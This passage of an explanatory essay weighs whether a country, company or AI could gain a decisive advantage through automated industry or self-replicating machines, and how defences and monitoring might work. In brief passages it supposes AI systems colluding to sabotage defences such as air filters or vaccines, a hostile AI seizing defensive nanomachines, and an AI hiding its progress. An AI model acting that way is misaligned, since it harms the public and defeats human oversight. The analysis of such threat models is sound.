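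Forethought looked at a slower route, in which a country gains a decisive advantage through economic growth alone. If every country grows at the same steady rate, their shares of world output never change. Forethought expects automation to make growth speed up as economies get larger, which would let the largest economy pull away. But if the United States had a quarter of world output and all other countries traded as a bloc, the bloc would be the larger economy and would outgrow it. A country would therefore need more than half of world output before it could pull away. Forethought thinks this is plausible, because Britain's share rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would give the United States around 70 per cent.

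No country can make everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive. Forethought assumes that every country's output would fall to a third, which leaves the leader's share unchanged. This is rather favorable to the leader, because a country that lost access to Dutch lithography and Taiwanese chip plants might suffer much more than one that kept it.

The objection that Forethought takes most seriously is that followers can copy inventions without repeating the research. Much of this copying would happen in the normal course of business. American AI companies would want to sell advice to German factories, for example, because most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States. The new robots would then be made in Germany. Stopping this would take a large, well-coordinated effort, which Forethought thinks might come from an alliance against authoritarian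 countries or from a small group that had seized power.

Forethought considers it less likely that one company could outgrow the world. A company with $1 trillion of physical capital and a nine-month lead over its rivals would have to double that capital every month to pass the roughly $400 trillion owned by everyone else. At one doubling a year, it would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months. According to a later note on the page, the scenario is more plausible than before, because the company might by then have AI much more capable than the first systems to match human workers.

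A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* doubted that copying another country's research would stay easy, because once AI systems did all the sensitive work, no human would know enough to leak it and no spy could join the all-AI team. The commenter thought that even a small nation could outgrow everyone else if it had a sizeable head start and faced neither an attack nor a very strong embargo. An embargo could stop a small nation whose robots needed foreign parts, but if the nation did not need distant suppliers, its rivals would have to attack it or let it grow.

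### Would defenders have the same technology?

Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objects that the scenario has the leading AI's abilities rise sharply while everyone else's barely change. He argues that if AI can design a plague, other AI systems should be able to design defences. Shib Magazine's *The Warning and the Fallout* lists measures he proposes, including early detection of pathogens and immunity that people could update against new threats.

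Buterin's argument is a good reply to any story in which one side invents everything. But it works only if defenders have capable AI systems that are not colluding with the attackers, because the defences would also come from AI. In *AI 2027*, the most capable American and Chinese systems come to an agreement, and systems in that position could sell people bad air filters or quietly delay a vaccine.

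Defenders also need time to build, and equal technology does not make up for a late start. If two sides have identical replicators that double every day, and one side releases its machines ten days before the other, the late side will have about a thousandth as many while both keep doubling. The late side may catch up once the early side runs short of sunlight or food and its growth slows, but much of the harm may be done by then.

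In a conversation with 80,000 Hours, Buterin described conditions under which his optimism would fail. He said the worst case was a sudden leap, such as the discovery of nanotechnology, that lets whoever finds it expand at once and make all the later discoveries too. If progress is gradual, competitors are more likely to keep up with one another. Robots and factories would probably improve gradually, but the first working free-living replicator could be the kind of leap he fears.

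### Automated industry in the hands of a state

A government could use automated industry against other countries or its own people, even if no AI turned against its owners. Binder points out that a state with few people but a large robot industry could produce more weapons than a populous rival, and would need hardly any workers to build them and fewer and fewer soldiers to use them.

Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, suggest that having twice a rival's GDP could be worth 30 years of technological advantage. The comparison seems to come from ordinary growth, which takes about 30 years to double a country's output. It probably overstates the military value of expanding production without improving technology, because a country with twice as many factories making the same tanks would still lack the better tanks that 30 years of technological progress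 would bring. Davidson and MacAskill also raise the possibility that authoritarian governments could lose the race to build human-level AI but win the industrial race that follows.

Binder's more worrying claim is that full automation could make governments less dependent on their own citizens. Governments have always needed people to pay taxes and fight, which has given the public some hold over its rulers. Rulers funded by oil can often ignore the public, and Binder thinks full automation could put every government in that position. Similarly, Tom Davidson told 80,000 Hours that industrialisation helped democracy emerge because countries gained from having educated, free people, and that AI could reverse that incentive.

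Oil states also show that the outcome is not fixed. Norway earns a lot from oil and gas but is still a democracy, partly because its institutions were well established before it found them. The danger seems greatest where institutions are already weak, or where a few people control both the robots and the army.

For the risk of permanent dictatorship, freedom from human labour is enough. A dictator with robot factories and no human soldiers might still import chips, but the government could no longer be brought down by strikes or by soldiers refusing to fire. Foreign suppliers might still have some influence, if they were willing to use it. If such a regime spread across the world and could never be removed, it would count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, even if nobody had lost control of an AI.

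### Freitas's plan for monitoring and defence

In his 2000 paper on replicators that consume the biosphere, Freitas made three recommendations:

- An immediate international moratorium on building artificial replicators that forage for themselves. It would cover physical machines but not software simulations, and would leave purely biological organisms to existing rules on genetic engineering.
- Continuous infrared monitoring of the Earth's surface from satellites, to find unexplained hot spots and track the amount of living matter.
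- A long research programme on defences, including simulated attacks, ways to tell friendly machines from hostile ones, and eventually defensive machines. He also wanted sampling on land, at sea and in the air.

The moratorium looks poorly suited to stopping a hostile AI. It would allow simulations, which could be most of the design work if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that invention is mainly thinking. It would also exempt engineered cells and animals, the route that is already furthest along. It could still be useful against companies and hobbyists.

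Heat monitoring has gaps too. Freitas imagined machines on the sea floor that fed on methane and dissolved carbon dioxide. He calculated that if they copied themselves every 1,000 seconds, they would noticeably warm the water near the bottom once their total mass reached about 20,000 tonnes. Slower machines give off less heat per kilogram, so by the same formula, machines that took a day to copy themselves could reach 1.7 million tonnes before the warming was noticeable. Even then, detecting it would require thermometers all over the ocean floor.

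Freitas designed a defence against machines that darken the sky. Tiny robots that could not copy themselves would carry an extremely fine net down through the atmosphere and filter out the attackers. Each of a million launch sites would need 88 kg of robots, or 88,000 tonnes in all, and one sweep would take about 24 hours. But his fastest attackers would darken the sky only about three and a half hours after being detected, so a sweep that began at detection would finish long after the sky had gone dark.

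He suggested that a net with 10,000 times the volume could filter the whole atmosphere in about 15 minutes. By his figures, defenders would have to make 44 million tonnes of netting and put it in position beforehand. The slower net might still work after the sky had gone dark, because the attackers would no longer be growing exponentially.

Freitas gives a simple condition for holding a population of attackers steady:

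mass of defenders ≥ mass of attackers × (time to find and disable one / time for one to copy itself)

If a defender needs an hour to find and disable an attacker that copies itself once a day, the defenders need only a twenty-fourth of the attackers' mass. When attackers are rare, finding one may take much longer than disabling it, so defenders need the most mass relative to the attackers at the start, when stopping them would do the most good.

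A clever attacker would build up quietly and begin the destruction only when it had enough machines. Freitas thought defenders would have three advantages during the quiet phase: they could prepare in advance, they would not have to copy themselves while fighting, and, as Bradbury also argued, destroying machines takes fewer resources than building them. Once the destruction began, only their preparation would still be a full advantage.

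The computer scientist Bill Joy, who wanted people to give up research in this area, called such a defence "outlandishly dangerous". He had a point, since it would put huge numbers of tiny machines all over the world under somebody's control. If an AI controlled them and turned hostile, it would already have a weapon that people had built. Making the machines unable to copy themselves reduces this danger but does not remove it.

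Freitas and Merkle thought that banning the research would mainly hold back the defenders. They quote the law professor Glenn Reynolds, who blamed an 1875 British law against private experiments with explosives and rockets for German missiles hitting London rather than British missiles hitting Germany. The example is weak because the United States had no such national law and did not build a missile like Germany's either, while the German army spent a great deal of public money on its rockets. The general argument is stronger, because 44 million tonnes of defensive netting would have to be prepared in advance.

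### What to watch

Most of the early signs would come from ordinary industry. When asked what they would look for over the next two or three years, Cotra and Lee both named humanoid robots, which Lee in particular regards as an early warning. If robotics advances quickly but few of the new robots are humanoids, he expects people to remain essential. If companies can use humanoids in more and more jobs, the last tasks that need people may disappear within a decade or so.

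Cotra would like to see graphs of how good robot hands are and how many humanoids factories produce. She also asks whether a team with $100 million could build a great hand today. If it could, hands are poor mainly for lack of money and demand, and may improve quickly once someone wants to pay for better ones. If general-purpose robot control made no progress in the next couple of years, she would expect the robot route to take longer.

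Her most useful proposal is still a map of the AI supply chain, with a count of the people it needs, that researchers would update over time. A fall in that count from tens of millions to a few thousand would matter much more for safety than another record year for robot sales. Governments could start counting now by asking chipmakers and power companies which jobs would stop production if nobody did them for a week.

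Counting workers would give no warning of a replicator invented in a laboratory. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a very low probability on that route, and her indicators for robots do not cover it. The signs would be machines that place thousands of atoms one after another without a mistake, a synthetic cell that makes its own ribosomes, or an automated laboratory that runs for months without a technician. Researchers have so far published their progress on the first two, but a company or an AI that wanted to keep its lead would have a strong reason to stop publishing.
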